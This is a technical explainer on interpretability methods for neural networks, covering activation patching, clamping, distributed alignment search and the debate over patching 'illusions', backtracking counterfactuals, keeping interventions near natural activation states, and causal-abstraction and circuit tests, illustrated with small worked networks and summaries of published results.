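The information travels through h3. The neuron h1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The neuron h2 is dormant, because the output depends on it but its value is the same for every input.

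We now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The original state is (1, 0, 1). The two inputs differ by 4 in h1, and the patch spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would give the same output, but here h3 hasn't changed. Patching h1 or h2 alone would have no effect on the output. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected neuron, h1, and reaches the output through the dormant neuron, h2.

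Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with two names, where the model must track which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this information among the 3,072 hidden neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The layer passes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from the output. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

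They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where 100% would leave the model with no preference on average:

| Patched activations | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
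| MLP layer, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect the model's output, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Every direction there affects at least one later component, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if it didn't affect the three main name-copying heads. The strongest evidence is that they could find an MLP direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which can't contain a learned mechanism.

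They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They conclude that patching is more trustworthy in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have added at that position passes through it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that the direction everyone agrees is correct also fails the test. In the copying network, the direction along h3 has a disconnected part, because the output stays the same when h3 rises by 2 for every 1 that h2 falls. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

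That figure depends on a detail. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues write that restoring the length would make the loss even larger, but in this network it removes the loss:

| Direction | Output of the patch | Without disconnected part | Without it, restored to length 1 |
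|---|---|---|---|
| Along h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between h1 and h2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The wider objection still holds for this network, because the test doesn't separate the two directions under either convention. The network has a single output, so removing the part of each direction that doesn't affect that output leaves the same direction in both cases. The MLP layer in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish directions there.

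Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They would treat a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can exaggerate an effect, since it falls by about half when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a 46.7% reduction is substantial for one component, because three such components together would flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may only insert the other fact's answer.

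The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, about 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about what a dormant route means. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. They also write that interchange interventions stay within the natural states by construction. This is true of copying the whole hidden layer, but not of either patch in the copying network. Its natural states have the form (x, 0, x), while patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and the other patch gives (3, 2, 1). Both are unnatural, but only the second reaches the output through a neuron that is normally silent.

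### What later work has settled

Some researchers now design their experiments to reduce this problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, patches only in the residual stream and chooses groups of directions that carry nearly independent information, without training them to maximise the patch's effect. When the groups are nearly independent, swapping in one group's values from another input is more likely to produce a state that some real input could also produce.

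A useful comparison is with a patch that copies the whole state and involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when an experimenter divides a state into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up approximately to the effect of the whole. In a linear network the sum is exact. In the copying network, patching from 5 into 1 has these effects:

| Part of the state | Change in output |
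|---|---|
| Halfway between h1 and h2 | +4 |
| The perpendicular direction, h1 minus h2 | −4 |
| h3 | +4 |
| Whole hidden layer | +4 |

The misleading direction can change the output, but on natural inputs the perpendicular direction always cancels its effect. The misleading patch has the same effect as copying the whole layer, so comparing those two doesn't reveal the problem. Copying only h1 and h2 does reveal it, because that has no effect. In GPT-2 Small, the test equivalent to copying h1 and h2 was patching the entire MLP layer.

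Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks and 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In the model's last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. Directions trained with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger answer, had a larger effect than copying the whole state on almost every task, and three times the effect on movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed the objective to aim for the effect of switching the input, so the excess came largely from the training objective. In earlier layers, learned directions also changed the output at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect, though mostly by small amounts.

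These results show a difference between what the network does and what a trained patch can make it do. They don't settle whether to call that difference an illusion, which Tanyel and Ayvaz regard as a question of interpretation.

Testing whether hidden pathways affect real experiments is harder, because nobody knows in advance which patches succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026) got around this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

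DAS readily found the planted pathways. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", and the pathways drove some units outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small, where the model's own signal is strong, but it reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures show how often training settles on a strong hidden pathway when one is present, not how often such pathways exist.

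The distance between a patched state and the nearest natural states did not identify the false successes. Liu and Chen scored each detection method by how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the false successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a hidden pathway.

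In a better test, Liu and Chen forced every later hidden neuron to stay within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Checking the combination raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those cases, but was still no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. Unnatural combinations are therefore much harder to detect than individual neurons out of range, as they were for h2.

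In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on out-of-range neurons. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had first found and the one along which the activations varied most, 49 of the 154 successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to rely on such neurons. The low figure for standard methods is reassuring only about individual neurons leaving their normal ranges, because in the models with planted pathways the same test caught 80% to 94% of false successes when neurons left their range and at most 2.6% when they did not.

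### Harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on what the researcher concludes from it. Their edit in case 1 shows that adding the difference of means makes the network output "class A". For someone who only wants to control the network, it doesn't matter that u3 was inactive before, provided the edit also works in the other contexts where they will use it. But the edit is not evidence that the network normally recognises class A through this direction.

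We can judge clamping h2 to 0 on (1, 1) in Network A in the same way. The resulting output of 2 correctly shows that p depends on h2 and that h2 normally lowers the output on this input. It is a poor measure of how well the network could do without h2's information, because part of the error comes from spoofing. It would be wrong to include 2 in a list of the outputs the network can give in use.

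Some claims can be tested only with unnatural states. Networks A and B, for example, agree in every natural state, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by creating an unnatural one. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) makes the general point that an experiment can distinguish two proposed mechanisms only if they disagree in at least one of the states the experiment creates.

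Take a component a that feeds a component b, and suppose that normally a = 1 and b = 2a. One proposed mechanism predicts the output from a and b, and a rival adds the term (a − 1)(b − 2a) to that prediction. Different experiments give this term different values:

| Experiment | a | b | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a to 3, let b respond | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Patch b to 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Patch a to 3, hold b at its normal value | 3 | 2 | −8 |
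| Patch a to 3 and b to 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Patching one component at a time cannot reveal the extra term, whatever values the experimenter chooses. Holding b fixed does reveal it, but would miss a term such as (a − 1)(b − 2), which is zero whenever either component has its normal value. Patching a to 3 and letting b respond would expose that term, because b rises to 6 and the term becomes 8.

Connections in trained models are not perfectly linear, so the interaction is only partly hidden. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers, in GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the interaction predicted from the connection had a mean square more than ten times as large when they patched both layers together.

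An interaction that clamping makes visible may still be negligible in a particular case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions between components grow with the distance between the normal and patched activations, and are negligible if the model is nearly linear between the two. Kadu and colleagues measured one such interaction directly in GPT-2 Small. They fixed the output of a name-copying head and changed an earlier head that feeds it, to see whether the name-copying head's effect depended on the earlier one. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its usual size. They call the result exploratory, but a repeat of the test on 24 new prompts met the limits they had set in advance for all eight sentence templates.

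## Can a neuron's value be changed while keeping the network in natural states?

Clamping h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1) creates an unnatural state because h1 stays at 2. Changing the input until h2 reaches 0 avoids this because the network computes both values from the same input. Other methods change activations directly but are designed to keep them close to natural states or to detect when a departure matters.

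### Changing the input until the neuron reaches 0

Bleher calls the first approach coherent counterfactual ablation. It moves the input in small steps until the chosen neurons output 0. Many directions would lower them, so each step uses the smallest input change that lowers all the active ones at the same rate:

v = J⁺u

Here u is the desired change in the chosen neurons and v is the change in the input. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each chosen neuron with respect to each input. Multiplying its pseudoinverse, J⁺, by u gives the smallest v that produces u, or comes as close as possible if no v does. The slopes change when a ReLU neuron switches on or off, so the experimenter has to recompute J along the way.

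On (1, 1), raising either input by a small amount raises h2 by the same amount, so J = (1, 1). The smallest change that lowers h2 by 1 lowers both inputs by 0.5. The table compares this path with clamping h2 to the same values while the input stays at (1, 1):

| h2 | Moved input | h1 after the move | Output of A and B after the move | Output of A, h2 clamped | Output of B, h2 clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
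| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Every state on the path is natural, but some may be off-distribution. For example, a network given only binary inputs never reaches h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5. In an image classifier, the smallest change to the pixels may produce an image unlike any photograph.

The drawback is that h1 changes as well. Lowering h2 from 1 to 0 adds 2 to the total that enters p, and lowering h1 from 2 to 1 subtracts 1, so the final output of 1 reflects both changes. With this method, a neuron that has no effect can even appear to have one. For example, clamping a copy of h2 that has no outgoing connections would change nothing, but moving the input until that copy reaches 0 still raises the output from 0 to 1.

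Moving the input also can't distinguish Network A from Network B, because g stays silent whatever the input.

### Results on small classifiers

Bleher tested the method on networks that classify points (x, y) by quadrant and have seven or eight hidden neurons. For each neuron or group of neurons, Bleher moved each of 128 inputs to suppress the group, then tested which other neurons changed significantly. Each significant change counts as a link from the group to the affected neuron.

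In one hand-built network, two first-layer neurons output x and y for a point (x, y) in the upper right quadrant, and a second-layer neuron outputs x + y. Suppressing the second-layer neuron moves the point diagonally towards the origin, which lowers both first-layer neurons. The method therefore finds links running backwards, from the second layer to the first, although the network has no such connections. Of the ten links between pairs of neurons in this quadrant, four follow actual connections, two join neurons in the same layer and four run backwards. Bleher takes a backward link to show that the later neuron can't be switched off in this network without also reducing its inputs.

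Bleher compared the links that follow actual connections with the results of four standard methods for finding important connections, which patch each connection or estimate the effect of patching it. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the standard method also kept all of these links.

The method can't reach some combinations of neuron values. In a second hand-built network, one neuron outputs x + y and another outputs 2 − (x + y) on part of the lower right quadrant. Lowering one raises the other, so the method can't suppress both and the input stays where it is, whereas clamping could easily set both to 0. Both neurons output 0 at (−1, −1), but the method doesn't find that point because it uses only local slopes. Bleher notes that the path can also get stuck where a neuron switches on or off.

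Bleher hoped the links would reveal groups of neurons that jointly represent a feature. Trained networks had more links than the hand-built ones, with up to 365 neurons and links in total, compared with at most 23. But networks with random weights, which classified points no better than chance, gave structures of similar size. For one quadrant, the trained network's structure had 220 elements, while those of three untrained networks of the same shape had 370, 419 and 8. Bleher concludes that a structure's size doesn't show that the network learned it.

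The number of possible links also grows so quickly with the number of neurons that the method currently works only for small networks. Text is another problem because tokens are discrete, so the input can't be changed in small steps.

### Surgical and backtracking counterfactuals

Clamping a neuron and moving the input correspond to two ways of understanding a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In a deterministic world, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) explain in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, an event could have been different only if something had broken the laws of nature or if the starting conditions had been different. Clamping fits the surgical, or interventional, reading, in which a law is broken. The philosopher David Lewis took this view and imagined a small miracle, and in Pearl's do-operator the replaced equation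 is the miracle. Moving the input fits the backtracking reading, which keeps every law and changes the starting conditions.

They illustrate the difference with Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. On the surgical reading, if A had not shot, the captain would still have signaled and B would still have shot, so the prisoner would still have died. On the backtracking reading, A always obeys the captain and the captain always obeys the court, so if A had not shot, there would have been no order. B would not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive. Clamping h2 corresponds to the surgical reading, since h1 stays at 2, while moving the input corresponds to the backtracking reading, since h1 changes along with h2.

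A surgical counterfactual in a deterministic model has one answer, but a backtracking one can have several. In another of their examples, X = U1, Y = X + U2 and Z = X + Y + U3, and the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Setting Y to 3 by surgery gives Z = 3. Backtracking also gives Z = 3 if only U2 changes, but it gives 4 if only U1 changes and 3.5 if both change equally. The researcher therefore has to define which changes in the starting conditions count as small, and Bleher uses the ordinary distance between inputs.

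At the other extreme, the researcher can ignore the original input and draw a new one from the usual distribution. The backtracking answer for h2 = 0 in Network A is then the observed average E[y | h2 = 0], which is 2/3 for binary inputs, rather than the interventional average of 1.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that two causal models give identical backtracking answers if they have the same variables and each variable takes the same value in both models under all starting conditions. To apply this to the example networks, we can add g to Network A with an outgoing weight of 0. The two networks then agree on every variable for every input, so no backtracking experiment can separate them, however it measures closeness.

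A backtracking question may also have no answer. No input gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so "what if h2 had been 0 while h1 stayed at 2?" can be answered only by surgery. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes the related point that one can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the two readings as complementary. Surgery suits questions about what a variable causes, while backtracking suits diagnosis, where the question is what must have been different earlier. For a neuron, surgery tests what later layers do with its value, and backtracking shows which inputs would give it another value and what else would change with it.

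Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, developed a practical algorithm that searches for the smallest change in the outside variables that produces the desired value. They tested it on images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. When they asked for a brighter digit, the algorithm also made it thicker, whereas a surgical change to the brightness would have left the thickness unchanged. They also show that their method includes, as a special case, a popular way of explaining classifiers, which is to find the most similar input that would get a different label.

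### Training an intervention to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues, who proved that patching single neurons often produces unnatural states, also tried to reduce the problem. DAS training normally rewards only the desired answer, so they added a term, the counterfactual latent loss, that penalises differences between patched and natural states.

The researcher first needs a proposed explanation in terms of a few variables. Suppose these are the colour and shape of an object, and the patch should change a red square into a blue square. The researcher collects activations from real inputs that show blue squares, averages them to get a target t, and compares the patched state h with the target:

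L = ½ · (squared distance between h and t) − ½ · (cosine of the angle between h and t)

This is lowest, at −½, when h equals t. A weight ε sets how much L counts relative to getting the desired answer.

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, small values of ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the patch's accuracy. The other experiment used artificial activations with ten classes arranged by two meaningful features, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Grant and colleagues compared ordinary DAS with a version trained only on a modified form of the loss L, applied only to the learned directions. With the modified loss, the earth mover's distance from natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches gave the desired answer 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% for ordinary training. The new directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

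The method needs enough natural examples with the right combination of variables. The dataset for the Llama experiment contained few such examples, so the researchers had to generate more. An average of natural states can also be unnatural. In Network A, averaging (0, 0) and (2, 1) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5, which no input produces.

Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure from natural states can still activate hidden pathways. In Network B, for example, starting from the natural state (1, 0) and raising h1 to 1.1 is enough to activate g. Liu and Chen's results support this warning, since their false successes often lay close to natural states.

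### Choosing replacement values from similar inputs

A simpler option is to patch from an input that closely resembles the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, says that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, and that off-distribution states are among its main risks.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applies this to a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. To avoid the shifts that zeros or random noise can cause, the researchers used three kinds of replacement activation. One was a component's mean activation over 1,000 equations from the model's training. For the other two, they swapped an operation in the formula, such as the sine in x1 + sin(x2), for a related one, then used either the average activation over several such variants or the activation from the closest variant. A person has to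 decide which operations are suitable substitutes.

A similar source input reduces the mismatch but seldom removes it. Suppose we patch h2 into a run of Network A on (1, 1):

| Source input | Patched h1, h2 | Natural h2 for this h1 | Output after the patch | Normal output for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9, 1 | 2, 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The second patch is only 0.1 away from h2's natural value, but it also tests only a small change. Neither output matches the network's normal response to the source, because h1 still has its value from (1, 1).

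### Moving altered states back

Another approach is to make the change first and then move the result to the nearest natural state, which can partly undo the change. After do(h2 = 0) on (1, 1), the state is (2, 0), and the nearest point on the bent line of natural states is (1.5, 0.5). Both networks output 0.5 there, but h2 is no longer 0. If h2 must stay at 0, the nearest natural state is (1, 0), which Bleher's method also reaches.

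Nobody has a formula for the natural states of a large network, so researchers approximate them. Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural states nearest to the altered one, calculating the main directions in which they vary, and keeping only the part of the change that lies along those directions. The researcher can then test whether the discarded part affects the output. Grant and colleagues describe this method as an approximation that can fail, especially when a change has an effect only in other contexts.

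*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on one billion activations from a language model's residual stream. To correct a steered activation, they mixed it equally with random noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct the activation more, but preserves less of the original change.

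They tested the correction on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Another language model scored how fluent the text was and how strongly it expressed the intended concept. For 500 randomly chosen features in the 8-billion-parameter model, the correction gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. In one example, uncorrected steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase over and over, while the corrected version produced a proper sentence.

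The correction also changes unaltered activations. Passing them through it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. The diffusion models have up to 3.4 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU. They mostly cover a single layer and treat each token's activation separately, so corrected activations at different positions may still be inconsistent with one another. Better fluency is useful for steering, but it isn't evidence that the corrected state is one the prompt would normally produce.

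A researcher can also plan a route through the natural states from the start. In Network A, moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) keeps the output at 0, because h1 is always twice h2. The natural route bends at (1, 0), where the output is 1. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) follows natural routes by fitting a curve or surface to a layer's natural activations and replacing the layer's whole activation with successive points along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two kinds of route in a language model and reports that steering in a straight line tends to push predictions away from the target distribution, while following the curve keeps them closer to it. These methods replace many neurons at once, so they test the layer's joint state rather than the role of one neuron.

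### Checking for unnatural states

Instead of preventing departures, a researcher can measure them and treat the suspicious cases with caution. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, μ is the mean of the natural ones, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. The distance takes into account how neurons normally vary together. The library flags values above 2 by default. For h1 and h2 with the four binary inputs, this gives:

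| h1, h2 | Natural? | D | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 or 2, 1 | yes | 1.73 | no |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1 | no |
| 2, 0 | no | 3.32 | yes |
| 1, 0.5 | no | 1 | no |

The check catches (2, 0), even though both values are ordinary on their own. It misses (1, 0.5) because it approximates the natural states as an oval cloud, when they lie on a bent line. The threshold also has to increase with the number of neurons, since the average squared distance of natural states equals that number. With 4,096 neurons, a typical natural state has a distance of about 64.

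*reward-lens* then classifies a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score, and as pernicious otherwise. For do(h2 = 0) on (1, 1), this rule would misclassify the clamp in both example networks. It would classify the clamp as harmless in Network B because the output doesn't change, even though the clamp activates the hidden pathway through g. Network A has no hidden pathway, but its output changes by 2, so the clamp would be classified as pernicious there.

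A more direct check, which Grant and colleagues recommend as a possible safeguard, is to compare which ReLU neurons are active in the altered run with which are active on natural inputs. In Network B, this check detects the clamp because g becomes active. In Network A, the clamp activates p, which is also active on (0, 1), so the check does not detect it. Recording each neuron's range as well would show that p has risen to 2, above its natural maximum of 1.

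These checks work best for individual neurons. A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, so in a large network even an ordinary input may produce a pattern that the researcher has never recorded. Neurons with smooth activation functions also have no clear point at which they switch on.

### Training the network to handle interventions

The remaining option is to train the network to respond sensibly when its neurons are clamped or patched. Dropout does this for clamps to zero. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) do it for patching in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They write a simple causal model of the task and assign each of its variables to a group of neurons. They then copy those neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, make the same swap in the causal model, and train the network to match the causal model's answer.

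Their smallest example is a linear network for "and", which should say "true" only when both inputs are 1:

```
h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1
```

A positive output means "true", and the network answers correctly on all four inputs. The proposed explanation is that h1 represents x1 and h2 represents x2. If so, patching h1's value from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should give "true". But the patched run has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, a pair of values that none of the four inputs produces, and its output is −0.05, or "false". Across all possible swaps, the network's answer matches the explanation's prediction 81.25% of the time. After a single training step on this swap, the output for it rises to about 0.13, and the network's answers match the predictions on every swap.

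Geiger and colleagues also trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits, where the top left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. The test images contained digits in positions where they had not appeared in training:

| Training method | Correct answers on test images | Correct answers after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Swapping digits in the input images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
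| Swapping activations | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swapping activations and predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Swapping digits in the images also keeps every state natural, and it did almost as well as swapping activations. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, swapping parts of the sentences gave nearly perfect answers, but when the researchers patched activations, the results agreed poorly with the causal model. Swapping activations during training gave nearly perfect results on both measures.

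This kind of training requires the researcher to know a suitable causal model in advance and to choose which neurons should represent each variable. The choice of swaps also mattered in the image task, where accuracy on the test images fell to 0.09% when the researchers swapped activations only between matching positions in the grid. As with dropout, retraining replaces the network the researcher may have wanted to explain.

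## How is clamping used to test an explanation of the network?

An explanation of a network usually claims that certain neurons compute something recognisable, for example that h2 in Network A detects when both inputs are on. If so, clamping h2 to 0 should make the network behave as if it had not detected this. Researchers test such claims by making the same change in the network and in a simpler model that represents the explanation, and comparing the outputs.

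### Causal abstraction

The simpler model is also a causal model, usually with a few variables that take values such as true and false. An alignment specifies which neurons represent each variable, and how to translate their activations into its values. In their work on distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues call the simpler model a constructive causal abstraction of the network if it doesn't matter whether one intervenes first or translates first:

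translate(network after the intervention) = explanation after the translated intervention

This has to hold for every input and every intervention on the network.

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they mostly run the network on one input, the base, while clamping the aligned neurons to the values they take on another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the explanation produce the same output.

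Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network for "and", with weights rounded here to two decimals:

```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8
```

A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four binary inputs. The proposed explanation is that h1 represents x1, h2 represents x2, and the output combines them. To test the claim about h1, we patch it into a run on (0, 1). The base input already has x2 = 1, so the explanation predicts "true" whenever the source has x1 = 1:

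| Source | h1 from the source | h2 from the base | Output | Network's answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.08 | true | true |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false | true |

The second swap contradicts the explanation. Both sources have x1 = 1, but h1 differs between them because it also depends on x2.

Each of the two neurons has 16 pairs of base and source, so there are 32 swaps. The network matches the explanation on 30 of them, for an IIA of 93.75%. But a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the explanation predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps. This network fails two of the eight swaps where the explanation predicts "true". The "and" network from the previous section, which has an IIA of 81.25%, fails six of the eight.

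A failed test can also mean that the explanation has the right algorithm but the wrong location for its variables. In this network, apart from rounding, 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1 and 0.94·h2 − 0.34·h1 equals x2. If we swap these combinations instead of the individual neurons, the IIA is 100%.

### The same test on Networks A and B

A natural explanation of "exclusive or" uses two variables. U is true if at least one input is on, V is true if both are, and the answer is "yes" if U is true and V is false. We can align V with h2, reading 0 as false and 1 as true, and count any output above 0.5 as "yes".

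Swapping h2 between the four binary inputs gives 16 cases. Network A matches the explanation in all of them, but Network B matches in only 13. The three failures have (1, 1) as the base and one of the other inputs as the source. In these cases, the swap sets h2 to 0, so the explanation predicts "yes". Network A outputs 2, which counts as "yes", while Network B outputs 0 because g becomes active.

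The score depends on how often each input appears. If (1, 1) made up only 1% of the inputs, Network B's IIA would be about 99%. The score also does not account for the size of the output, so an output of 2 counts as fully correct for Network A, even though the network never produces it without clamping.

Network A's perfect score covers only these swaps. If we clamp h2 to 0.5, the network outputs "no" on (0, 1) and "yes" on (1, 1). U is true for both inputs, and V has the same value for both, whether we read 0.5 as true or false. The explanation therefore predicts the same output for both inputs and is wrong about one of them. By the strict definition, the explanation isn't a constructive abstraction of Network A.

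### Necessity and sufficiency

Some explanations identify a circuit but not what each part computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the usual two requirements. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by clamping the named neurons. They test sufficiency by clamping all the others, or by starting from an input that lacks the relevant information and patching in only the named neurons' activations from an input that has it.

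For Network B, clamping to 0 gives these outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1):

| Circuit | Sufficiency test: the rest clamped | Necessity test: the circuit clamped |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, p | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| h1, p, g | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| h1, p | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two circuits pass both tests, although the unaltered network never uses g. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem. If either of two parallel pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them will pass, whichever it is.

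We can tell the two circuits apart by clamping the remaining neuron to its mean instead of 0. The first circuit's outputs don't change, because the mean of g is 0. The second circuit's outputs become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so its output is now the same for one active input as for two.

In a large model, a sufficiency test of a small circuit clamps nearly everything outside the circuit, which can take the network far from its natural states. A necessity test changes much less, but other components can compensate and hide the circuit's role.

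### Two subcircuits that behave alike

A toy experiment from 2026 shows how much clamping can add to a comparison of inputs and outputs. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough to list every subcircuit, meaning every way of keeping some neurons and connections and removing the rest. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four binary inputs. The researchers compared the two best candidates, numbers 34 and 44, on noisy inputs and on unusually large ones such as (0, 10), but these tests didn't clearly favour either one.

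They then clamped neurons. If a neuron belonged to both the full network and the subcircuit, they clamped it in both and compared the changes in output. If it belonged only to the full network, they checked that clamping it made little difference, since leaving it out of the subcircuit implies that it is irrelevant.

| Neurons clamped | Values in the normal range | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 matched the full network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits passed |
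| Outside the subcircuit | Little effect, so both passed | Every subcircuit failed |

The researchers think they learned little from the extreme values inside the subcircuits because tanh levels off, so two subcircuits with different weights can end up in the same state.

The failures outside the subcircuits are harder to interpret. A tanh neuron's output never exceeds 1, so it can add at most 0.1 to the next neuron's total through a connection with weight 0.1. If the experimenter clamps the output to 100, the neuron adds 10. Clamping can therefore make a connection dominate the result even if its effect in normal use is small enough to leave out of the explanation.

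Patching separated the candidates more clearly. Several subcircuits had perfect scores for necessity and sufficiency, but only number 34 scored highest on two further tests, in which the researchers patched everything outside the subcircuit. But versions of number 34 with the same neurons and different connections all scored the same. This is only one very small network, but the researchers could check every candidate in it, which is impossible in a language model.

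### Is the circuit consistent and specific?

Knowing that a circuit is necessary for a task can still leave it largely unclear how the model does that task. In their May 2026 study, Li and Subramani therefore propose two more requirements. A circuit should be consistent, so that mostly the same units matter on different examples of the task, and specific, so that unrelated tasks have different circuits.

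One study used two methods to select the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples of a task. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples. When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuit contained a median of 88.6% of an example's selected units with one method and 78.4% with the other. When the units were individual neurons, the medians were only 3.9% and 4.5%.

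The results for specificity were the opposite. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, unlike those made of heads and blocks, so neither kind met both requirements. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features in one model gave results similar to those for neurons.

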